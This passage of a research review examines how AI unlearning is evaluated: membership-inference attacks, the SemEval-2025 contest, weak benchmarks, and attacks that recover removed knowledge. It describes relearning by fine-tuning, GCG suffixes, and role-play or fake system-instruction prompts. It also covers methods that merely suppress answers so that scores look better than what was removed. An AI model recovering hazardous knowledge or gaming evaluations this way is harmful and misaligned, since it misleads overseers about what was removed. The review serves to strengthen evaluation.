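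Without any unlearning, the population attack and U-LiRA were both right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with SCRUB or SPARSITY, the two strongest methods, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. If the population attack scored 54%, for example, U-LiRA would score between 58% and 62%. The methods ranked similarly under both attacks, so a weak attack may be enough to rank methods even when it badly understates the leak.

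U-LiRA's accuracy is an average, so Hayes and colleagues also looked at individual images. Under every method, some images in the forget set became easier to identify after unlearning. Unlearning could also make retained images easier to identify, probably because many methods train the model on the retain set again, so it memorises those images more thoroughly. NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, increased the risk for nearly 70% of the retained images examined.

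They fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google language model, on 300 invented texts, applied unlearning, and found the same gap between attacks. U-LiRA's accuracy stayed at or near 80% for private details and false statements. Random strings were harder to detect after two passes of unlearning, then became easier again because the model assigned them such low probability that they stood out. The experiment was small, with 20 models that had seen the texts and 20 that had not.

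U-LiRA assumes an attacker who knows the training procedure and has the compute to train many models, which Hayes and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic. They justify the assumption on the grounds that privacy is a worst-case property and that most unlearning papers don't state a threat model. U-LiRA is also not the strongest possible attack. In a constructed case where unlearning gave the scores two peaks, its accuracy was about 58% because it fits bell curves to the scores. A version that made no assumption about the shape of the distribution reached nearly 80%. A per-example attack can therefore still need to be adapted to the unlearning method.

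Membership inference also tests something narrower than whether the information is gone. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) distinguishes privacy (whether a model reveals that it was once trained on a sample) from efficacy (whether unlearning removed the sample).

### SemEval-2025: the same idea with language models

Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, describe a competition on unlearning for language models, part of a yearly series of shared tasks in language processing. They fine-tuned two versions of the open model OLMo, with seven billion and one billion weights, to memorise 1,387 documents of three kinds:

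- short stories written by another language model
- invented biographies with details such as phone numbers and home addresses
- real biographies from Wikipedia

About half the documents of each kind were for forgetting and half for keeping. As in the NeurIPS competition, teams submitted code, and the organisers ran it on private data. They could not simply hand over the private documents and ask for finished models, because a team could then have trained a fresh copy of OLMo on the retain set alone. They received more than 100 submissions from 24 teams. (*ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), by the team that came second, gives 26 teams.)

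The final score is a plain average of three numbers:

$$\text{Final}=\frac{\text{Task}+\text{Membership}+\text{MMLU}}{3},\qquad \text{Membership}=1-2\,|\mathrm{AUC}-0.5|.$$

The task score is the harmonic mean of twelve results, so one very low result pulls the whole score down. The results come from having the model complete a passage and answer questions for each kind of document, in both the forget and retain sets. AUC measures how well an attacker can use the model's loss to separate forgotten Wikipedia biographies from similar ones the model never saw. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The table shows results for the larger model.

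| Team | Task | Membership | MMLU | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA256 (disqualified) | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 |
| AILS-NTUA (winner) | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 |
| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 |

The winning team used gradient ascent on small portions of the forget set, mixed with a larger amount of retain data, and trained only low-rank additions to the weights. ZJUKLAB merged an unlearned model that forgot too much with one that forgot too little.

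### Gaining points without removing knowledge

SHA256 had the highest final score in the table, even though its unlearning had badly damaged the model. MMLU accuracy fell from 0.494 to 0.275, barely above chance. (*SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) reports a 46% loss.) Because MMLU counts for only a third of the average, losing nearly all the general ability it measures lowered the team's score by just 0.073 points. The organisers had foreseen this and disqualified any entry on the larger model with an MMLU score below 0.371, three-quarters of the original. They set no such limit for the smaller model, whose accuracy was close to chance from the start, and SHA256 came second there.

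The limit may have changed how teams tuned their entries. Most submissions finished above it, which Ramakrishna and colleagues take as a sign that teams deliberately stopped unlearning before reaching it. The winner also stayed above the limit, but its model reportedly produced garbage for certain prompts.

A hypothetical entry shows a different weakness. Suppose a team trains the model to deflect every question about the forget set, and leaves everything else unchanged. The knowledge stays in the weights, but the questions and passage completions cannot detect it, so the task score could be as high as 1. Even with a membership score of zero and no loss on MMLU, the final score would be

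$$\frac{1+0+0.494}{3}\approx 0.498,$$

enough for second place. ZJUKLAB's actual scores are close to this pattern, though that does not mean that its method only suppressed the answers.

ZJUKLAB's membership score of 0.048 is hard to interpret because it could mean an AUC of either 0.976 or 0.024. At 0.976, the model still fits the forgotten biographies better than biographies it never saw. At 0.024, it fits them worse, as PaLM 2 did with the random strings. Ramakrishna and colleagues suggest that some information remained in the weights, but the published score is consistent with either AUC. Even a good membership score would be weak evidence of unlearning, because it comes from one population-wide attack on one of the three kinds of document.

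### Benchmarks with public questions

Most unlearning papers rely on public benchmarks, which lack the hidden data of a competition. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 in *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* and found that 82% used separate sets of forget and retain questions. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31%.

They then made small changes to popular benchmarks without trying to attack the models. They assumed a user who asks ordinary English questions on the benchmark's subject, without optimised strings or access to the weights. Even so, some changes brought out supposedly forgotten information, and others made models fail on information they should have kept.

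Questions that involve both the forget and retain sets caused particular trouble. For example, a user might ask in one sentence where a forgotten author was born and what a retained author is best known for. If the unlearning method was tuned on separate questions, the model may answer both halves and leak the birthplace, or answer neither and lose knowledge it was supposed to keep. The usual scores would not show either problem, because every test question belongs entirely to one set.

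Thaker and colleagues also point out that public test questions encourage overfitting. Some benchmarks supply no data to unlearn, so the test questions define what the model should forget. A developer who builds a filter for incoming questions then has little to tune it on except the questions later used to score it. WMDP, TOFU and an earlier Harry Potter benchmark all came with warnings about their limits, but Thaker and colleagues found that most papers using these benchmarks treat them as measures of success without repeating the warnings.

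*PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that TOFU, MUSE and WMDP test only passive attackers, who read the model's outputs without trying to recover the information. This is a fair description of the standard scores, although WMDP's developers also ran probes and a GCG search on their own method. Besides direct questioning, PrivUn uses two active attacks, one that puts examples of private details in the prompt and one that fine-tunes the model. The private details come mainly from Enron company emails that a US regulator made public. In this test, the developer knows only part of what the model should forget.

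Chen and colleagues examined 19 methods and found that most changed mainly the final layers and left the earlier ones almost unchanged, so fine-tuning could bring the details back. Their own multi-layer method still let fine-tuning recover about 30%. They also found that Min-K, a common membership test, was useless here. Its AUC was 0.436 before unlearning and 0.424 after, both worse than guessing. A developer who relied on Min-K could have reported that an attacker learned nothing, but could have reported the same before unlearning.

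PrivUn clearly improves on passive questioning, but it runs the same kinds of attack on every method, so it is closer to a standard suite than to an adaptive test.

### Contests since 2025

Later contests have moved towards testing against attackers, but mostly for other problems. *The Genμ Challenge @ U&Me 2025 Workshop* (2025) asked teams to remove a concept from a text-to-image model and make the model withstand adversarial prompts meant to bring the concept back. ECCV's *The 3rd Workshop and Challenge on Unlearning and Model Editing (U&ME)* (2026) lists another edition for September 2026.

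IEEE SaTML's *Call for Participation* (2025) announced a 2026 contest on removing backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) from language models. The task is close to unlearning, but the call is only for defences. One of the 2026 contests at another AI conference, IJCAI (2026), covers both attack and defence, but its subject is the security of AI agents. There seems to be no contest yet in which some teams remove knowledge from a model and others try to recover it.

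### Four requirements for a good protocol

A competition comes closer to measuring the worst case if it hides its test data, includes attackers who know each method, states everyone's budget, and holds another round of attacks once the methods are public.

| | Hidden test data | Attackers who know the method | Stated budgets | Another round after publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2023 | Yes, with a fresh split for the final ranking | No, though thresholds are fitted to each entry | Eight hours for unlearning; 512 models of each kind for the attack | Organisers rescored top entries with the same kinds of attack |
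| SemEval-2025 | Yes | No | A time limit for unlearning; no attacker who searches | None reported |
| TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, standard scores | No | No | None for an attacker | Only when other researchers choose to attack |

The competitions' main strength was their use of hidden data. Triantafillou and colleagues also kept their attacks secret so that teams would not design entries around them, but this secrecy does not help an attacker learn about the defence. Shankar and colleagues want evaluations to include adversaries who know the unlearning procedure, because a competent attacker would quickly exhaust a fixed set of prompts.

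Such a test became possible after the NeurIPS competition closed, when six of the leading teams described their methods on Kaggle. *Deep Unlearn* (2024), a benchmark for image classifiers, cites these descriptions. The organisers' later analysis used more models and checked whether the thresholds had overfitted, and the ranking held. But it did not include attacks designed from the teams' descriptions.

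Many of these limits come from the computing power and labor that evaluation requires. The most rigorous version of the NeurIPS evaluation requires training 20,480 original models and as many retrained ones, compared with one original and 512 retrained models in the competition. Triantafillou and colleagues note that approximate unlearning loses its purpose if checking it takes far more compute than retraining. Ramakrishna and colleagues had no retrained model for comparison because producing one would have meant repeating OLMo's pretraining. They used small models because most teams had little computing power, and they had to repair almost every submission by hand before it would run.

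Automatic scoring was the only practical way to handle 1,923 submissions, because nobody could have designed an attack for each. That objection is much weaker for the few winning entries. The NeurIPS organisers studied only seven entries in detail, and a second round could offer prizes for breaking those. Finding attackers should be possible, since the contest Nasr and colleagues ran against jailbreak and prompt-injection defences drew more than 500 people.

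## What should a claim of robustness report?

Most unlearning methods never enter a competition, so readers have to judge them by what their developers report. "Robust to relearning" could describe a method that withstood 50 steps of fine-tuning at one learning rate, or one that withstood months of work by an expert. Developers have to give enough detail for readers to tell the two apart.

### From the 2019 checklist to unlearning

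Researchers working on image classifiers had the same problem. In 2019, Nicholas Carlini and eight colleagues published *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which contains a checklist of common evaluation mistakes. They included each item because they knew of several flawed evaluations in which checking it would have revealed the mistake. Much of the list also applies to unlearning.

| Item for image classifiers | Equivalent for unlearning |
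|---|---|
| State the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities | The same, including whether the attacker has the original model or any of the forget set |
| Attack the whole defence, end to end | Attack the version people will use, with any filter, adapter or compression in place |
| Change the attack's loss to suit the defence | Fit the attack to whatever the method changes in the model |
| Do not test only with attacks used in training | If training simulated fine-tuning, try other settings and other kinds of attack |
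| Report accuracy on unaltered inputs | Report general ability after unlearning, and again after each attack |
| Check that doubling the number of steps does not help | Run longer and try other learning rates until the score stops rising or the budget runs out |
| Plot success against the size of the change | Plot the recovered score against the attack budget |
| Try new attacks on defences known to be broken | Try them on a model known to be hiding the knowledge |
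| Describe every attack and its settings | The same, with the number of settings tried |
| Release the code and the exact model tested | The same, unless the removed knowledge is dangerous |

Testing an attack on a model known to still contain knowledge that it doesn't reveal is especially useful. If the attack recovers nothing from that model, its failure against a new unlearning method is not evidence that the method removed the knowledge. Łucki and colleagues' safety-trained model could be used for this test, since it kept its hazardous knowledge but refused to use it.

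The checklist also assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which says that a system may depend on a small secret, such as a key, but not on a secret design. The secret should be easy to replace and impossible to work out by querying the system. RMU's random direction would make a poor secret, because replacing it means unlearning again and anyone with the weights can estimate its effect by averaging activations. Athalye and colleagues similarly hold that a threat model should assume the attacker at least knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can query the model. For an unlearned model, the training algorithm includes the unlearning method.

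They also point out that a defence is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one. Unlearning differs somewhat, because one of the standards for a pass compares the effort of an attack with that of learning the subject from scratch. But increasing the fine-tuning steps an attack needs from 10 to 100 makes no practical difference to an attacker who can run 10,000.

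Carlini and colleagues warn against following their checklist mechanically, since a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest known defences do not. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), which presents a way to train image classifiers, answers the checklist item by item in an appendix, but some of the answers give too little detail. For accuracy on unaltered inputs, the entire answer is "We reported." For the threat model, the appendix mentions that the defence has no detector, denoiser or masked gradients, which describes the defence but not the attacker. The team ran a varied set of attacks, including one designed for its own model, so the evaluation was better than those answers suggest, but a reader still needs the details to judge it.

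### What unlearning adds

A report on unlearning also needs four items missing from the image checklist. The most important is how the attacker's data relates to the forget set and the test questions, because this determines what a high score means.

| What the attacker trains on | What a high score afterwards suggests |
|---|---|
| Text that contains the test answers | Perhaps only that the attack taught them |
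| Part of the forget set that reveals nothing about the test questions | The model still held the knowledge |
| Harmless text on a related subject | The model probably still held it, if the tester has checked for overlap |
| Unrelated text | The model still held it, and ordinary users may restore it by accident |

Second, a report should say how many attack settings the tester tried on each model and which questions they used to choose among them. Third, it should give the model's general ability after the attack and the minimum ability required for the attack to count. Fourth, it should give the result of the same attack, tuned just as hard, on a reference model never trained on the material to be unlearned. If no such model exists, the developer can report how the attack performs when it uses data unrelated to the answers.

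### The mean, the maximum and the number of tries

An attacker who repeats a run with new random seeds can keep the best result. Suppose the accuracy that an attack really recovers varies from run to run around a mean of 40%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The tester measures it on 100 questions, which adds a sampling error of about 4.9 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of

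$$\sqrt{5^2+4.9^2}\approx 7\ \text{points}.$$

If the scores follow a bell curve and their errors are independent, the highest of $n$ measured scores is on average

$$40+7\,m_n,$$

where $m_n$ is the average maximum of $n$ draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.16 for 5 draws, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. Part of the winning run's lead is luck, however. If the tester takes the attacked model from that run and gives it new questions, its expected score is only

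$$40+\frac{5^2}{7}\,m_n.$$

| Number of runs | Mean of all runs | Best run, on the questions used to choose it | Same run, on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 40% | 48% | 44% |
| 20 | 40% | 53% | 47% |
| 100 | 40% | 58% | 49% |

With 100 runs, the mean understates what the attacker ends up with by 9 points, and the raw maximum overstates it by about as much. A report that gives the mean, the maximum, the number of runs and the chosen run's score on new questions avoids both errors. (In practice all the runs usually answer the same questions, so their errors are partly shared and the overstatement is smaller.)

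The maximum also rises with the number of runs, though more and more slowly. Going from 5 runs to 100 adds about 5 points on new questions. If a developer attacks their own method 5 times and a rival's 100 times, the rival's will look worse even if the two are equally vulnerable. A fair comparison uses the same number of runs for both.

Five runs are few even for showing that an attack fails. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times and found successes that the original tests had missed. But an attack that works 45% of the time will still fail five times in a row with probability

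$$0.55^5\approx 5\%,$$

so five failures do not rule out an attack that succeeds almost every other time. Twenty failures lower that limit to about 14%.

The maximum can also be taken separately for each question. The image checklist recommends this, because different attacks may succeed on different examples. If $s_a(x)$ is the score of attack $a$ on question $x$, then over $n$ questions

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \max_a s_a(x)\ \ge\ \max_a\frac{1}{n}\sum_x s_a(x).$$

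Suppose three attacks each extract a different 30 of 100 phone numbers. The best single attack recovers 30%, but someone who runs all three recovers 90%. For privacy, this combined rate is the better measure. It is a bad measure for four-option questions, because at least one of eight attacks that guess independently at random will pick the right answer $1-0.75^8$, or 90%, of the time, and the attacker would not know which of the eight to believe.

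### Three papers from 2026

Three recent papers illustrate what papers report. *KUDA* presents an unlearning method that shifts a model's internal representations. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) trains a model to be uncertain about the forget set. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) tests methods that other teams developed. These papers were chosen as examples, so they cannot show what is typical of the field.

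| | *KUDA* | *BLADE* | *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | An unspecified adversary who tries to recover the knowledge | Mostly a user with query access; for relearning, someone with the weights and the forget set | A user who can send prompts repeatedly |
| Attack fitted to the method | No, three existing attacks | No, though one attack searches for a suffix on each model | No, but another model rewrites prompts that fail |
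| Budget | Compression to 8 and 4 bits; the main text gives no search budget | 200 search steps for a suffix; one pass over the forget set for relearning | Eight kinds of prompt, with retries, on 40 questions |
| Seeds | The main text gives none | Five for the main results, one for the suffix search and for relearning | 1,280 scored replies, equal to one per method, kind of prompt and question |
| Release | Code | Code and settings | Uses the public OpenUnlearning toolkit |
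| Outside test | No | No | Yes, of four methods |

Neither *KUDA* nor *BLADE* mentions a release of its unlearned weights in the main text. An outsider would have to run the code and might not get the same model.

*KUDA* claims to remove 88.8% of the hazardous knowledge stored in Zephyr-7B. This figure combines adjusted scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions, with no attack on the model. RMU scores 86.7% on the same scale and base model, yet Łucki and colleagues completely restored an RMU model's accuracy on the biology questions. The scale therefore can't distinguish removed knowledge from suppressed knowledge. *KUDA*'s separate robustness tests cover membership inference, a prompt attack and quantisation. None involves fine-tuning, although the paper notes that fine-tuning on the retain set can restore removed information.

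Toufikuzzaman and colleagues report much more, including a result that counts against their own method, BLADE. In the abstract they call it stable, meaning that it copes with larger forget sets and repeated unlearning. They say in the main text that relearning degrades its performance, call it "susceptible" in the limitations section, and give the size of the loss in an appendix. One pass of fine-tuning on the forget set lowered BLADE's composite score on TOFU by an average of 69%, compared with 61% for PDU, the strongest rival.

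A fall in a composite score is hard to interpret. The score here is the harmonic mean of three numbers: general utility, one minus the probability of the correct answer, and one minus the overlap between the model's reply and the correct answer. BLADE starts at about 0.80, so a 69% fall takes it to about 0.25. If utility stayed near 0.60, the probability and the overlap must both have risen to about 0.8, so the model could again produce most of the answers. But the attack trained the model on the same answers used to score it, so some of the rise was probably new learning. TOFU comes with a model retrained without the forget set, and running the same attack on that model would show how much.

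Comparison with the retrained model also changes how BLADE's ordinary scores should be read. For the smallest forget set, the retrained model's replies have an overlap of 0.41 with the correct answers, even though it never saw them, probably because many answers repeat words from the question. BLADE's overlap is 0.04, and it sometimes answers with strings that are not language. BLADE's composite score is higher, at 0.81 against 0.66. Under a relative standard this is not a better result, because BLADE's replies make it easy to distinguish from a model that never had the data.

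The other two papers treat values near zero as best on PrivLeak, a membership-inference score that all three use. BLADE scores 88 on the smallest forget set, which Toufikuzzaman and colleagues count as no leakage. They acknowledge that a high positive value nominally means too much unlearning, but argue from the model's performance on retained data that it did not unlearn too much. An attacker could still recognise the forgotten examples even if the model performs well on other data.

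In BLADE's suffix test, the attack never succeeded on the smallest forget set, but the test covered only 25 questions. If the true success rate were 11%, a test of that size would still show no successes about one time in twenty. PDU's 4% rate comes from a single question, so the test can't rank the two methods. The paper lists this attack as black-box, although GCG needs the model's gradients and so assumes access to the weights. The attack also puts the suffix after the question, a position where GCG had failed against RMU for reasons unrelated to whether the knowledge was gone.

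An attack fitted to BLADE would start from its loss, which stops raising the model's uncertainty about the next token once it reaches 70% of the maximum. The loss controls how widely the probabilities are spread but not their order, so an attacker who can see them could check whether the correct answer still ranks first in a short list of candidates. A simpler attack is to switch off the separate low-rank adapter that holds BLADE's changes, which brings back the original model. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues count this as an advantage, but anyone who receives the adapter and the model separately can do it too, so a report should say whether the developer merges them before release.

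Gupta and colleagues attacked four unlearning methods, several of which score above 0.91 on an ordinary test of forget quality, which measures how closely a model's behaviour on the forget set matches that of a retrained model. They had a second language model write prompts, such as role-play or fake system instructions, and rewrite the ones that failed. Between 72.8% and 84.3% of the replies counted as leaks, close to the 87.5% before unlearning. Asking the same questions plainly in seven other languages produced only 2.95% leaks, so a tester who relied on translation would have concluded that the methods were robust.

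The high leak rates may overstate how much the model retains after unlearning. A reply counts as a leak if a judging model scores it above 0.2, and these scores closely follow word overlap with the correct answer (the correlation is 0.92). *BLADE* used the same benchmark and model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and found an overlap of 0.41 for the version retrained without the data to be unlearned. Many replies from a model that never saw the answers might therefore pass the 0.2 threshold. Multiple-choice prompts also include the correct answer. Measuring the retrained model's leak rate under the same prompts would show whether the high rates reflect retained knowledge.

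Gupta and colleagues checked ten replies by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict on seven, which they describe as useful but imperfect. With ten replies, the true rate of agreement could be from about 35% to 93%. All 1,280 replies also answer the same 40 questions about two invented authors, so they provide less evidence than 1,280 independent replies would.

### A claim that someone could refute

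Qi and colleagues recommend that developers limit their claims to a threat model they have tested thoroughly, and give burglar-resistant safes as an example. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Because the rating specifies the attacker, the tools and the time, a buyer who expects a better-equipped burglar knows to look for a higher one.

"Robust to relearning" names none of these. With invented figures, a bounded version for one model might read:

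> The attacker has the unlearned model's weights, knows the unlearning method and holds a random 80% of the forget set, but does not have the original model. They may fine-tune for up to 2,000 steps with 16 examples per step. Testers tried 40 settings, then ran the best one with 20 seeds. On 1,000 held-out facts that the training data does not reveal, these runs averaged 29% accuracy and reached 33% at most. Guessing scores 25%. The run chosen in advance, using separate questions, scored 31%. A never-trained model, attacked and tuned in the same way, averaged 28% and reached 32% at most. Runs counted only if MMLU accuracy stayed within 3 points of its value before the attack. The tests did not cover quantisation, direct edits to the model or longer training. An attack within these limits that beats the never-trained model by more than 5 points on new held-out facts would refute the claim.

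This is much less impressive than the original phrase, but another team can test it. Recovering the knowledge within 2,000 steps would refute the claim. If someone recovers it by quantising the model, the claim still stands because it never covered quantisation, but they have shown that it is of little use to a developer who plans to compress the model. The 2019 checklist makes the same distinction for attacks outside a defence's stated limits.

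The 5-point margin allows for sampling error. With 1,000 questions for each model, the difference between two scores near 30% has a standard error of about 2 points, so a gap of 1 or 2 points could easily be chance.

### Who should run the attacks?

Developers should attack their own method first, because they know it best and can fix problems before anyone relies on it. But they have usually just spent months trying to make attacks fail. The 2019 checklist recommends that they completely change their mindset and try as hard as they can to show that the defence does not work.

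An outside evaluator has more reason than the developers to look for a method's weak point, and can start after the method is final. Access to the exact model makes the search far easier. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defences as attacking them. Qi and colleagues could download the protected models, and at the request of TAR's developers they based most of their results on the corrected release, which rules out the objection that they attacked a faulty copy. Gupta and colleagues had to apply the unlearning methods themselves, so some of the weakness they found may come from their settings.

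A private red team, a group given confidential access by a developer or government, is the best choice when the test needs dangerous material. It can also keep its attacks secret, as the UK AI Security Institute did. However, outsiders cannot check its work. A statement that a red team found no serious problems is of little use unless it also gives the team's access, the hours and compute it used, the number of approaches it tried and its best result. OpenAI's researchers reported some of these details for gpt-oss, including the computing budget they assumed an attacker would have.

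These testers do different jobs, so one can't replace another. If a developer can arrange only one outside test, it should take place after the weights are final and before their release.

### Should the weights and the attack code be public?

The 2019 checklist recommends releasing both code and trained models. There is little reason to withhold either when the unlearned data is about TOFU's invented authors, because a successful attack reveals nothing harmful.

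When a model has unlearned hazardous knowledge, the risk added by releasing it with a script that undoes the unlearning depends on what is already public. Anyone can download the original Zephyr-7B or Llama 3 with its knowledge intact, so an attacker gains almost nothing from the unlearned copy and the script. Researchers can therefore share their work on such models openly with little added risk, and outsiders need that openness to find mistakes.

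Publishing tuned attack settings or restored weights is riskier when the developer has kept the original model private and released only the unlearned version, because it would spare later attackers most of the work. The developer can still publish the scores, the attack budgets and general attack code that runs on a harmless forget set, and give the hazardous data and tuned settings only to vetted testers. The public is then less able to check the result, so there is good reason to use more than one outside team.
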